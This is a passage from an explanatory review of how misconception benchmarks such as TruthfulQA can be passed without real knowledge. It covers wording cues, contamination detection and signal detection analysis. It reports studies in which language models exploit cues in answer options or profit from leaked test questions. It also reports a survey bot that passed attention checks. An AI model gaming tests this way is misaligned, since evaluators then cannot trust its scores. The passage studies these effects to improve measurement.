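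Some of the false answers read strangely because it is hard to assert a myth using several negations. A second language model flagged 40 of the pairs because the rewritten false answer no longer meant quite the same thing as its plain version. The researchers kept these pairs after checking the truth of every answer themselves. Awkward wording may have lowered the scores, but it can't explain why the same classifiers did better after training on the pruned pairs, a statistically significant improvement for five of the nine. On another 131 pairs, written without regard to these cues, pruning made no significant difference for any of the nine classifiers.

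### Do language models use these cues?

Even if wording alone can reveal the right answer, models that also see the question may not rely on it. Researchers debated this earlier for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Models trained on only the second sentence beat chance, which suggested that models trained on both might be ignoring the first. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, edited the first sentence so that the right answer changed, and found that models trained on both sentences could still change their answers to match. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, covered more tasks and found that some models do rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

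*Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?* (Balepur and Rudinger, 2024) uses 820 commonsense multiple-choice questions in matched pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options, such as "the sun" and "the rain", but different correct answers, so a model that ignores the question can't do better than chance. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order on these questions as on the original ones, so the options alone don't seem to explain any model's rank. The models could still have used cues in the options, because the ranking wouldn't change if they all relied on those cues to the same degree. The models are also long out of date.

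Newer models write out their reasoning, which gives researchers some evidence of how they choose. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the options without the questions. All beat chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7 percent on a grade-school science test where most questions have four options. The researchers read 180 explanations from three of the models. Some relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false options or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed at the question, it had identified the original in 83 percent of the cases where it chose correctly and 9 percent of those where it chose wrongly. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it chose, though these explanations passed several consistency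 checks.

Models exploit answer options when they can. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) compared 27 models on 15 sets of questions, with and without answer options. Large models did significantly better when they could reason after seeing the options than when they had to write their own answer. Many of the questions were in mathematics or economics, where a model can check each option against the problem. Checking options this way takes some skill and has little to do with opening negations.

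None of these four later studies tested whether models rely on denial when they answer TruthfulQA. A preference for denial wouldn't prove much, since a model that knows the facts will also deny most myths. Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that a negative answer is often appropriate to a question about a misconception, but they argue for pruning because they think a general test of truthfulness shouldn't reveal so much through its wording.

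### Questionnaires on which every answer is "false"

Psychologists built the same pattern into tests for people long before TruthfulQA. In 1977, Vaughan published the Test of Common Beliefs, which has 80 true-or-false statements about psychology, all of them false. Bensley, Lilienfeld and Powell (2014), in *A new measure of psychological misconceptions*, list several later studies that used the test or items from it. They point out that respondents could guess correctly once they noticed the pattern, and that people who tend to agree or disagree with everything would distort the results in opposite directions.

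In 1983, Brown reworded 18 of 37 false statements to make them true. Only 19 of the 37 items still misled at least half of his students, and he concluded that misconceptions might be less common than psychologists had supposed. Griggs and Ransdell (1987), in *Misconceptions Tests or Misconceived Tests?*, used a modified version of Vaughan's test and suggested that the test itself might be the problem. Of 60 items that researchers had used repeatedly, only 15 reliably met Griggs and Ransdell's criteria for a misconception.

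In *Students' misconceptions in psychology*, Taylor and Kowalski (2012) gave introductory psychology students 39 statements, 38 of them false. The scores give little sign that students noticed this pattern. Students who noticed would have scored close to 100 percent, but the average was 33 percent. Even if students had believed every myth at first, they could have reversed at most a third of their answers, by the two-answer formula used earlier. A habit of agreeing with statements may have hidden some suspicion, since it lowers scores on a test like this.

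Taylor and Kowalski also gave the students each item as a choice between two statements, one expressing the misconception and the other the research finding. The average rose to 41 percent. The format made little difference for some items. In both formats, about 10 percent of students rejected the learning-styles myth and about 48 percent rejected the ten-percent-of-the-brain myth. But the share who rejected the idea that dreams reflect symbolic wishes rose from 36 percent when it appeared as a single statement to 76 percent when students saw the alternative.

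Seeing the alternative may have made students think harder, but a forced choice can also introduce a new cue. In the sugar item, the myth is a flat claim that too much sugar makes children hyperactive, while the correct option is that sugar has "a limited effect on behavior". A student who has learned that cautious statements are usually right could choose correctly without knowing anything about sugar. Bensley and colleagues use the same format in their own test and balance how often each position is correct, but this doesn't remove a difference in tone.

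One-sided questionnaires are still in use. In *An extended refutation text and funny videos reduce notorious p-value misconceptions*, Hefter (2026) asked 157 psychology students to judge six statements about a p-value, the probability of getting results at least as extreme as those observed if there were no real effect. All six were wrong. Some students then read a text refuting the common misinterpretations, and everyone judged the same statements again. Those who had read the text improved much more than those who hadn't.

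A student could have improved by understanding the text, or by learning from it only that familiar claims about p-values tend to be wrong and then rejecting every statement. The results for individual statements suggest that many students did more than reject everything. Across all 157 students, including those who had read an unrelated text, the share who accepted that a p-value reveals the probability of the researcher's hypothesis fell from 63 to 39 percent, while the share who accepted that it predicts how often a repeated experiment would succeed fell only from 56 to 51 percent. If students had become suspicious of every statement, both shares should have fallen by similar amounts.

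Including true statements makes it easier to tell suspicion from belief. Rodríguez-Prada, Orgaz and Cubillas (2022), in *Myths in psychology*, gave 916 Spanish psychology students 74 statements, 33 of them worded so that agreeing was correct. Four of the six items with the strongest belief in the myth were true statements worded as denials, such as one saying that people don't commonly repress traumatic memories. Students who had learned to favor denials would have accepted these. Students who rejected every statement would have got them wrong, but would also have rejected the learning-styles myth, which most of the sample endorsed. The simplest explanation is that students really believed both myths, although some may have misread the negative wording.

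## What changes when the questions and their answers are public?

Anyone who has already seen a misconception item and its answer can answer correctly without suspecting a trick or studying the wording. Because TruthfulQA is public, both language models and human raters may have seen it. Researchers call this prior exposure "contamination."

### Three ways to arrive at "no"

Suppose a researcher asks three people whether swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. Ana used to think they did, but has since learned how digestion works. Ben remembers from an online quiz that the answer was "no", but he never thought about why. Carla has never seen the question, but she suspects a trick, so she rejects her first answer.

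All three now expect "no", so the item can't tell a mirroring explainer from a truth-tracking one.

Only Ana's unprompted belief about seeds has changed. Ben and Carla have changed only their working beliefs. If a child swallows a cherry pit, Ana won't worry that a tree will grow. Ben might, because he remembers only one question and its answer. Carla will go back to her old belief as soon as she stops suspecting a trick.

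A survey of beliefs before the test will identify Ana, and the researcher can drop the item for her. It will probably identify Ben too, because it repeats the question he remembers, but the researcher will wrongly conclude that he understands digestion. Carla may answer "yes" in the survey and "no" in the test, and so go undetected.

The earlier model needs only a small change to cover people like Ana and Ben. Let m be the share of raters who know the published answer, and suppose that the others keep their unprompted beliefs, which are right on a share a of the items:

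share right = m + (1 − m)a

With a = 0.1 and m = 0.5, raters are right on 55 percent of the misconception items. On ordinary items with a = 0.9, they are right 95 percent of the time. Accuracy on a balanced set then averages 75 percent, and the correlation between belief and truth rises from 0 to +0.5. Blanket suspicion can be detected because it lowers scores on ordinary items. Familiarity raises those scores slightly, so including ordinary items neither cancels its effect nor makes it detectable.

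### How the questions reach a model

Public test questions enter a model's training data most directly through copies of the test's files. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, describe how developers can collect these files unintentionally when they gather web text. They also list blog posts, teaching materials, and the example questions and answers used to teach models to follow instructions. Some developers may include test questions deliberately to raise their models' scores.

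Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, built a search engine for very large text collections and traced how test questions had got into them. Some tests had taken their questions from the web. Other questions had spread through online quizzes based on a test, or through papers and blogs that quoted a question as an example. TruthfulQA was not among the 24 tests they searched for, but its questions have had plenty of chances to spread in the same ways, since many papers on truthfulness quote them.

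Pages that debunk popular myths also contain the test's claims and corrections, often without any connection to the test. A model trained on many such pages may have learned the fact, as Ana did, or only that a particular phrase goes with the word "myth". Removing every copy of TruthfulQA from the training text would leave these pages in place.

### Looking for leaked questions

If the training text is available, researchers can search it for the test. Xu and colleagues cut each question into overlapping pieces of 50 characters and counted how many appeared in the text. They called a question "dirty" if at least 80 percent of its pieces appeared.

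This kind of search misses reworded questions, and even small differences in spelling or capitalization can hide a match. It can also produce false matches when questions are short. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?", a question from a test of common sense, turned up in a text unrelated to the test. TruthfulQA has similarly short questions, such as "At what age can you vote?", which is only 25 characters long. A match also shows only that the model could have seen the question, not that it remembers it.

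Most developers don't publish their training text, so researchers have also tested models for signs that they memorized the questions. One method hides a wrong answer option and asks the model to fill it in. Many wrong answers are possible, so a model that reproduces the exact wording was probably trained on the question.

A second method uses the order of the questions. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, start from the observation that a model with no knowledge of a test should have no preference for the order in which its questions appear in the published file. The method works as follows:

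1. Divide the file into blocks of neighboring questions.
2. Measure how probable the model finds each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block many times, and measure the average probability of the shuffled versions.
4. Subtract the second figure from the first, using logarithms of the probabilities.
5. Test whether the average difference across all blocks is greater than zero by more than chance would explain.

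To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia text in which they had planted known tests. They planted TruthfulQA ten times, and the method detected it with a p-value below one in a trillion. It missed all three tests that they planted only once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

The order test works only if the questions have no natural order. Oren and colleagues ensured this by shuffling their planted tests first, but a published file may group questions by topic. A model could then find the published order more probable simply because related questions are next to each other. The test also detects only exposure to copies of the file. As Braun (2026) points out in *Excess Separability*, it cannot detect that a model has seen the questions one at a time or reworded, which is how blogs and debunking pages would present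 them.

A third method uses the words in each question to which a model assigns the lowest probability. An unfamiliar text usually contains a few improbable words, so if even the lowest probabilities are fairly high, the text may have been in the model's training data. But a popular myth in its usual wording may contain few improbable words for any model, whether or not the test was in its training data.

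### What the detectors found in TruthfulQA

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, applied these three methods to 14 open models. They wanted models that had not seen the tests, so that they could then deliberately expose those models to the tests.

| Method | Sign of contamination | Models flagged on TruthfulQA | Closest other result |
|---|---|---|---|
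| Hidden wrong option | Overlap between guess and real option above 0.4 | gemma-7b (0.44) | Qwen2.5-32B and Yi-1.5-34B (0.31) |
| Order of questions | p-value below 0.05 | OLMo-7B (0.044) | Qwen2.5-14B (0.053) |
| Least probable words | Score at least as high as on a comparison text | None | – |

The methods didn't agree on any model. Gemma-7b showed no preference for the published order (p = 0.343), and OLMo-7B was unremarkable at guessing hidden options (0.25).

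OLMo-7B's result is weak evidence of contamination. With a cut-off of 0.05, each clean model has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, so the chance of at least one false alarm among 14 clean models is about 51 percent if the results are independent. Sun and colleagues still had good reason to exclude the model, because keeping a contaminated model would have been worse for their study than dropping a clean one.

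The score for gemma-7b is harder to dismiss, but TruthfulQA is poorly suited to a test that asks models to guess hidden options. Many of its wrong answers are paraphrases of one another (see the previous section), so a model given two versions of a false answer can produce something close to a third without having seen the test in training. A fair cut-off would have to allow for this, for example by measuring how well models guess the hidden options in newly written questions of the same kind.

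*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) makes such a comparison for machine learning and finance. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 guessed hidden options much less often in newly generated questions than in public tests. They still guessed a small percentage of the options in the new questions, which they can't have remembered. The comparison doesn't show how well these models know TruthfulQA, but it suggests that the method still detects something in recent models.

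None of these results can rule out contamination, because a model could have been trained on every TruthfulQA question in scattered blog posts and still pass all three checks. Looking inside models has not solved the problem so far either. Braun trained a probe on models' internal activity to separate possibly familiar items from unfamiliar ones, correcting for differences in the texts themselves. The probe detected no sign of contamination, even in models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. It is safer to assume that the training data of a model from the last few years included TruthfulQA in some form.

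### Changing the questions

Researchers can also reword the questions and see whether a model's score falls. It should fall if the model memorized the original wording, but not if it learned the fact.

Scores can also change for reasons other than contamination. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that rewording changes models' results in both directions, so some of what looks like contamination may only be sensitivity to phrasing. Reddy M and Karmakar paraphrased 100 questions from MMLU, which is a large collection of exam questions rather than a misconception test. Four of six models did worse, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59 to 68 percent, which memory of the original questions would not explain.

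Changing the answer options has a similar drawback. *None of the Others* (2025) replaces the right option with a statement that none of the others is correct, so a model can't pick an answer it has memorized. Scores fell by an average of 57 percent on MMLU, which is public, and by 50 percent on a private set of exam questions that models are much less likely to have seen. Most of the fall is therefore probably due to the difficulty of the new format.

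Sun and colleagues avoided this uncertainty by creating the contamination themselves. They took ten models that had passed all three checks and trained them on the test questions and answers. In the mild version, they mixed the questions with 20,000 unrelated examples. In the intensive version, they trained the models only on the test, three times. They also rewrote the questions in 16 ways meant to preserve their meaning.

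They then compared results question by question. In the next table, the first column of figures shows how often rewriting a question changed whether a clean model got it right. The other two show how often exposure to the original test changed the result on the rewritten question. If the rewrite were perfect, every figure would be zero.

| Change to TruthfulQA | Results changed by the rewriting | Results changed by mild exposure | Results changed by intensive exposure |
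|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 21% | 31% |
| Synonyms | 8% | 21% | 32% |
| Spelling mistakes | 8% | 21% | 31% |
| Translation into French | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| New context, syntax and wording | 21% | 17% | 26% |
| The same, plus extra wrong options in a new order | 28% | 17% | 28% |

Small changes to the test did not reduce the effect of exposure. The two heaviest rewrites reduced it somewhat, but they changed more results on their own than mild exposure to the unaltered test did. One of them turned "At what age can you vote?" into a question about voting in the United States, which made the original answer wrong.

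Sun and colleagues want to recover the score a model would have had without exposure, so they treat any remaining effect of exposure as a failure. In a test of explanations, the remaining effect could have several causes. A model that learned in training that watermelon seeds pass through the digestive system should still know it when the question is translated into French, as Ana would. A model that learned to prefer denials would also keep its advantage, since the translated answers are still denials. These rewrites don't change the true answer, so they can't separate knowledge from a rule of thumb such as preferring denials.

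An edit that reverses the true answer reveals more. *Hubble* (2025) planted questions in its models' training data from WinoGrande, a test of working out which of two things a word refers to. The questions come in pairs that differ by a small edit, which flips the answer. If a ball doesn't fit in a box because "it" is too big, "it" is the ball, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" is the box. The researchers planted only one question from each pair, and the models' gains on it did not carry over to its partner. Like Ben, the models had memorized particular questions without learning how to answer that kind of question. The effect was worse in the riddle study described earlier, where models that had memorized a riddle were less accurate on its de-tricked twin.

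### Remembering a question without profiting from it

A model can also memorize a question without this changing its answer. It might be able to complete the wording of a TruthfulQA question and still give the popular wrong answer, or it might have answered correctly without having seen the question. Braun describes earlier work by Magar and Schwartz that separates memorization, in which a model has stored an item, from exploitation, in which the stored item changes its answer. They found that memorization can happen without exploitation. Only exploitation affects a test of explanations, because the test depends on what the audience expects.

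When Sun and colleagues deliberately trained models on the answers to TruthfulQA, mild exposure raised accuracy by 4 to 30 percentage points, depending on the model, and intensive exposure by 13 to 54 points. Vicuna-7b, a small older model, gained the most in both cases. Because the training came shortly before the test, these gains are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for an ordinary model.

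*Benchmark Inflation* (Haimes, Wenner and colleagues, 2024) tests how much ordinary models had gained from the publication of TruthfulQA. The researchers wrote new questions to match TruthfulQA's "Misconceptions" category, basing each on a randomly chosen original and writing them without using language models. They then compared models' scores on the old and new questions. A model that had gained nothing from the publication should do equally well on both.

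The comparison is only fair if the new questions are no harder, so Haimes and colleagues ran four checks:

- Three models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both sets.
- People who saw two old questions and a new one picked out the new one 31 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.
- A language model trained to sort the questions into old and new was right 54 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected by chance.
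- A statistical comparison of the questions' meanings found no significant difference.

They then tested 20 newer models. Some scored as much as 16 percentage points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The difference was 13.1 points for GPT-3.5, 11.1 for GPT-4 and 8.5 for Mistral 7B.

This is the best evidence that models have benefited from TruthfulQA's publication, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The difficulty check had a margin of error of 7 to 8 points for two of the three old models, so it could have missed that the new questions were a little harder. The old models were also weak, and a difference in difficulty might affect only stronger ones. It is also unclear from the gap how the models benefited. Developers may have trained on the questions or used TruthfulQA scores to choose between versions of a model.

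Haimes and colleagues also compared these gaps with earlier results from Deng and colleagues, who had asked the same three models to fill in hidden wrong options.

| Model | Hidden options reproduced exactly | Extra points on the public questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 10% | 13.1 |
| GPT-4 | 12% | 11.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 15% | 8.5 |

The model with the most signs of memorization had the smallest gain in score. Haimes and colleagues say that three models are far too few to establish a trend, but the result is a reason against using signs of memorization to estimate how much a score is inflated.

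Further training can also make models forget test questions they have seen. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) added questions from seven other tests to the training data of small models. After enough further training on new text, the models lost all of the advantage this gave them, even on questions they had seen 144 times. In a larger model, OLMo-7B, seeing questions four times raised accuracy by an average of 17 points, and a fairly short period of further training removed 87 percent of that gain.

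A single copy of TruthfulQA seen early in training may therefore make little difference to a large model. But models are less likely to forget misconception items than most others, because corrections of famous myths recur all over the web. Bordt and colleagues found that models kept the largest advantage on questions that recurred throughout training.

### Raters who have seen it before

People who take part in many online studies see the same questions repeatedly. The Cognitive Reflection Test, whose three questions each have a tempting wrong answer, is a good case to study because researchers use it so often. In *The non-effects of repeated exposure to the Cognitive Reflection Test*, Meyer, Zhou and Frederick (2018) followed 14,053 online workers, some of whom took the test as many as 25 times. Each further attempt added an average of only 0.024 correct answers out of three, or about one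 more correct answer every 40 attempts.

We shouldn't expect the same from a test of explanations. The Cognitive Reflection Test doesn't tell people the answers, so someone who is satisfied with "100 minutes" has no reason to think again the next time. But a rater who reads a good explanation of why learning styles are a myth learns the answer. If she gets the same item in another study, she may remember it without the researcher knowing. If half of the raters know the published answers in this way, the formula above puts the whole group at 55 percent on strong misconception items, where the researcher expects 10 percent.

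A rater who can look up a question doesn't need to have seen it before. The human participant in the original TruthfulQA study was allowed to do this. Allowing it helps measure what a careful person can do, but a person who looks up the questions can't stand in for someone who believes the myths.

AI assistants make looking up answers much quicker. Suppose that 30 percent of raters paste each question into an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, and adopt its answer. The other raters are right on 10 percent of the misconception items. The group is then right on 34 percent, and a mirroring explainer that adapts to each rater will support the correct answer at the same rate. The problem is worse if the assistant runs on the same model that wrote the explanations, because those raters' verdicts then partly measure how consistent the model is.

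Some participants may be programs rather than people. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes a program that completes surveys by itself and passed 99.8 percent of attention checks. This shows that the usual attention checks wouldn't keep such a program out of a study, but it doesn't show how many studies such programs have entered. Automated raters would be especially damaging in a misconception test, because a program that answers as a language model normally does will reject most of the myths.

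### Simulated audiences that know too much

Researchers sometimes replace the audience with language models on purpose. In a misconception test, the models' answers need to reflect the misconceptions of the people they replace, but the models Koopman and Zuccon tested endorsed far fewer psychology myths than people did. At the rates they reported, an explainer that perfectly mirrored its audience's beliefs would support the truth 37 to 49 percent of the time with the people and 76 to 92 percent with the models, assuming that rejecting a myth means holding the true view.

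Those models were answering for themselves. Asking a model to play an ordinary person may not solve the problem, because its answers may still reflect knowledge that the person would lack. Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans and Replicate Human Subject Studies*, had models play participants in four well-known experiments. In one, people estimate quantities that few of them know, and their errors tend to cancel out when averaged. Some of the models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, gave answers that were far too accurate, which the researchers called a "hyper-accuracy distortion".

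Telling the model more firmly to make ordinary mistakes could produce the opposite error. A model told to believe popular myths may answer as if it believed all of them, which few real people do. Too many believers in the simulated audience would make a mirroring explainer look worse than it is with real readers, just as too few make it look better. The simulated audience needs to match measured belief rates item by item, since the average rate can be right even when the rates for individual myths are wrong.

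A model that remembers TruthfulQA from training also remembers its false answers, and on those questions it could use them to convincingly imitate a person who holds the misconception. On a myth that isn't in any published list, it might give the right answer instead. A simulated audience that looks realistic on TruthfulQA should therefore also be compared with people on myths that the model hasn't seen in a test.

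## How can a researcher tell suspicion from knowledge?

A researcher can often tell from a rater's answers to several kinds of item, though not from a single answer, whether she knows the research on learning styles, remembers that they are a myth, or only suspects a trick. The simplest check compares how often raters accept the popular claim on ordinary items, where it is true, and on misconception items, where it is false. This check needs no new data if the test included ordinary items. Other checks need extra questions or a pilot study.

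All of these methods work best if raters give their own answers before they read an explanation, because answers given afterwards also depend on how persuasive the explanation was.

### Signal detection analysis

Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say "yes". Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, traces it to studies of radar operators in the Second World War, who had to decide whether a blip was a plane or static. An operator could catch more planes by reading the screen better, or just by reporting more blips as planes, which also raised more false alarms.

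A rater in a misconception test has a similar task. Each popular claim seems true to her to some degree, and she accepts it if that degree passes a threshold. Accepting a true claim is a hit, and accepting a false one is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of ordinary items on which raters accept the popular claim, and the false alarm rate, F, is the share of misconception items on which they do.

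The standard version of the theory assumes that impressions of true claims follow one bell curve and impressions of false claims follow another of the same width. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. The formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

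c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z is 1.28 for 90 percent, 0 for 50 percent and −0.67 for 25 percent. A d′ of zero means raters can't tell true claims from false ones. A negative c means they accept claims readily, and a positive c means they reject them readily.

Suppose one group of raters accepts the popular claim on 85 percent of ordinary items and 25 percent of misconception items. The corresponding z-scores are 1.04 and −0.67, so d′ is 1.04 + 0.67 = 1.71, and c is −½ × (1.04 − 0.67), or about −0.18. The table compares this group with two others.

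| Invented group | Accepts on ordinary items | Accepts on misconception items | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspecting | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 |
| Blanket suspicion | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 85% | 25% | 1.71 | −0.18 |

The suspicious raters reject true claims as often as false ones, so their d′ is zero, the same as that of the unsuspecting raters. Scores on the misconception items alone would be misleading. The groups get 10, 50 and 75 percent of those items right, so the suspicious raters would seem to know half of the subject.

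The bias figure means little without a baseline. Signal detection theory treats a c of 0 as unbiased, but it would be a large change for people who normally accept 90 percent of the claims. Raters who clicked at random would also have a d′ and a c of 0. The researcher needs to know how similar people answer the same items when nothing hints at a trick.

That baseline may already include some doubt. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined results from 67 articles with 194,438 participants. People judged false news correctly more often than true news, by 0.32 standard deviations.

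Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game* that the difference between average ratings of true and false claims mixes discrimination with bias. The difference between acceptance rates has the same problem. With d′ fixed at 1, trusting raters might accept 98 percent of the true claims and 84 percent of the false ones, a difference of 14 points. If they only become more cautious, they might accept 69 and 31 percent, a difference of 38 points. They would seem to have learned a great deal, although their ability to tell the claims apart hasn't changed.

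Reversal doesn't fit the theory perfectly. A cautious rater moves her threshold, which changes c and leaves d′ alone, while a rater who reverses her answers also changes d′, even though she knows just as much as before. Suppose a group would normally accept 95 percent of the ordinary claims and 75 percent of the misconceptions, giving a d′ of 0.97. If they reverse 30 percent of their answers on both kinds of item, d′ falls to 0.21. If they reverse 90 percent, it falls to −0.56. A d′ that is positive in the baseline survey and negative in the test therefore suggests widespread reversal.

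Averages can also hide differences between raters. If half of the raters accept everything and half reject everything, the group accepts 50 percent of both kinds of item, although no individual rater does. Calculating c for each rater reveals the split, but averaging the results would hide it again because the positive and negative values cancel out. *Biased Judgment or Lack of Skill?* (Schemer, Tulin and Hameleers, 2026), a survey about Russia's war in Ukraine, avoids this by measuring the strength of the tendency to accept or reject claims, regardless of its direction.

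A smaller problem arises when a rater accepts all ten ordinary items, because z is infinite for 100 percent. A common solution is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of items, which turns 10 out of 10 into 10.5 out of 11, or about 95 percent.

### Warnings and training about fake news

Research on fake news shows why these calculations matter. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2021) recruited 2,994 American online workers and showed most of them six false and three true political headlines. Some participants first read a general warning about misleading articles, modeled on one Facebook had shown its users. The warning modestly lowered belief in the false headlines but also lowered belief in the true ones. Labels reading "Disputed" or "Rated false" lowered belief in the headlines that carried them, without measurably affecting belief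 in the unlabeled ones.

Training can have the same drawback as a general warning. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalyzed five studies of the Bad News Game and Go Viral!, a shorter game about COVID-19 misinformation. Participants rated true and false news items on a seven-point scale before and after playing.

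Modirrousta-Galian and Higham treated each point on the scale in turn as the threshold for calling an item true, and calculated a hit rate and a false alarm rate at each one. Plotting the hit rates against the false alarm rates gives a curve, and the area under it (the AUC) measures discrimination. Namjoo and colleagues used the AUC for wording cues. Unlike d′, the AUC doesn't require the two bell curves to have the same width. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measured bias on a scale from −1 (accepting everything) to +1 (rejecting everything).

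The table shows three of the comparisons.

| Group | AUC before | AUC after | Bias before | Bias after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 96 players | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Control group, 102 people | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, 58 players | 0.88 | 0.88 | −0.16 | 0.14 |
| Control group, 60 people | 0.87 | 0.86 | −0.21 | −0.14 |
| Go Viral!, 151 players | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
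| Control group, 235 people | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

In all three comparisons, the players became clearly more inclined to call news false. Their discrimination barely changed, except in the Go Viral! study, where it improved in both the players and the control group. The later experiment by Graham and colleagues gave a similar result. Their data were about eight times more likely if the Bad News Game had no effect on discrimination than if it had one.

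The largest of the five studies, with 13,564 players, did find a small gain in discrimination, from 0.88 to 0.91. Seabrooke and colleagues attribute this to the choice of true headlines. These had received so much news coverage that many players would have known they were true, so suspicion could hardly lower the headlines' ratings. An explanation test has the same weakness if its ordinary items are too easy. Even readers who had become suspicious of every item would still accept that fish live in water, so an item about that can't reveal blanket suspicion.

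Supporters of the training have replied with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos of this kind consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

Stafford finds this result persuasive but not decisive, because all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. If they share a flaw, such as false items that are unrealistically easy to spot, adding more such experiments won't remove it. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* combined 30 experiments with 30,530 participants and reached the opposite conclusion. Media literacy training and inoculation made people more likely to call information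 false but didn't improve their discrimination. Paying people for performance improved discrimination without making them more suspicious.

Changing the training may help. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues added exercises to the games in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*. In one of their experiments, which Seabrooke and colleagues summarize, people who only played the Bad News Game shifted toward answering "false" by 0.35 standard deviations. With the exercises, the shift was 0.16, and discrimination improved by only 0.06.

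The dispute over training is unresolved, but both sides now measure discrimination and bias separately. A researcher testing explanations should do the same, because suspicion may affect answers differently on different sets of items.

### Telling knowledge from recognition

Signal detection analysis can't show how raters tell true claims from false ones. In the earlier example of selective recognition, raters reverse their answers on 90 percent of misconception items and 10 percent of ordinary ones. They accept the popular claim on 18 percent of the misconception items and 82 percent of the ordinary ones, which gives a d′ of 1.83 and a c of 0. Raters who had studied the subject could produce the same figures.

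De-tricked twins can help because they look like misconception items but have a different true answer. For the question "Do people learn better in their preferred learning style?", a twin might be "Do people differ in how they like to learn?" The true answer to the twin is yes, even if matching lessons to people's preferences doesn't improve learning. The next table shows how four kinds of rater would answer.

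| Rater | Better in preferred style? (true: no) | Differ in how they like to learn? (true: yes) | Can exercise improve mental function? (true: yes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the myth | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knows the research | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recognizes the topic as a myth | No | No | Yes |
| Suspects every question | No | No | No |

A rater who knows the research changes her answer when the facts change between versions of the question, while a rater who remembers only that learning styles are a myth says "no" to both. The researcher can then use the unrelated question about exercise to distinguish this second rater from one who suspects every question.

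The researcher can include twins in the signal detection analysis by calculating the hit rate from them instead of from the unrelated ordinary items. Knowledgeable raters who accept 82 percent of the twins keep their d′ of 1.83. Raters who recognize the topics and reverse their answers on the twins as often as on the originals accept only 18 percent, and their d′ falls to zero.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, similarly used matched questions to study the Moses illusion. Each of their 40 trivia questions, 26 of them from an earlier study, had a sound version and a distorted one. For example, the sound version of one question asked how many animals Noah took on the Ark, and the distorted version replaced Noah with Moses. Each of 98 students answered one version of every question, 20 sound and 20 distorted. The instructions warned that some questions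 might be unanswerable.

On average, the students chose "can't say" for 7.9 of the distorted questions and 2.1 of the sound ones. If they had chosen it only out of suspicion, the two numbers would have been about equal. Counting "can't say" as a hit on distorted questions and a false alarm on sound ones gives a d′ of about 1, so the students could partly tell the versions apart. They still answered almost half of the distorted questions as if nothing was wrong.

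Twins are better at exposing recognition than at proving knowledge. A rater who has only memorized the published answer may notice that the twin is a different question and answer it with common sense. If half of the raters in the example did this, the group would accept 50 percent of the twins, and its d′ would be 0.92. The researcher would detect some recognition but underestimate how much there was.

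How easily raters notice the edit depends on the wording. Almost everyone would notice it in "Do people learn better in a language they know well?", so this twin would catch few raters who rely on memory. But if a twin is too subtle or sounds strange, even knowledgeable raters may get it wrong. Before using a twin, the researcher should check that both experts and people who believe the myth answer it correctly.

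Each rater should see only one version of an item, because comparing the two would reveal what the researcher changed. The researcher can then measure how common recognition is in the group, but can't tell whether a particular rater knows the answer to a particular item.

Twins also work for language models, as the riddle study showed. A check for leaked questions can find signs that a model has seen an item, but a twin tests whether the model's answer changes with the facts. The same model can answer each version in a separate conversation, so it can't compare the two.

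### Comparing first and later items

If raters become suspicious during the test, they should accept the popular claim less often on later items of both kinds. Their answers to the first item come closest to their unprompted beliefs.

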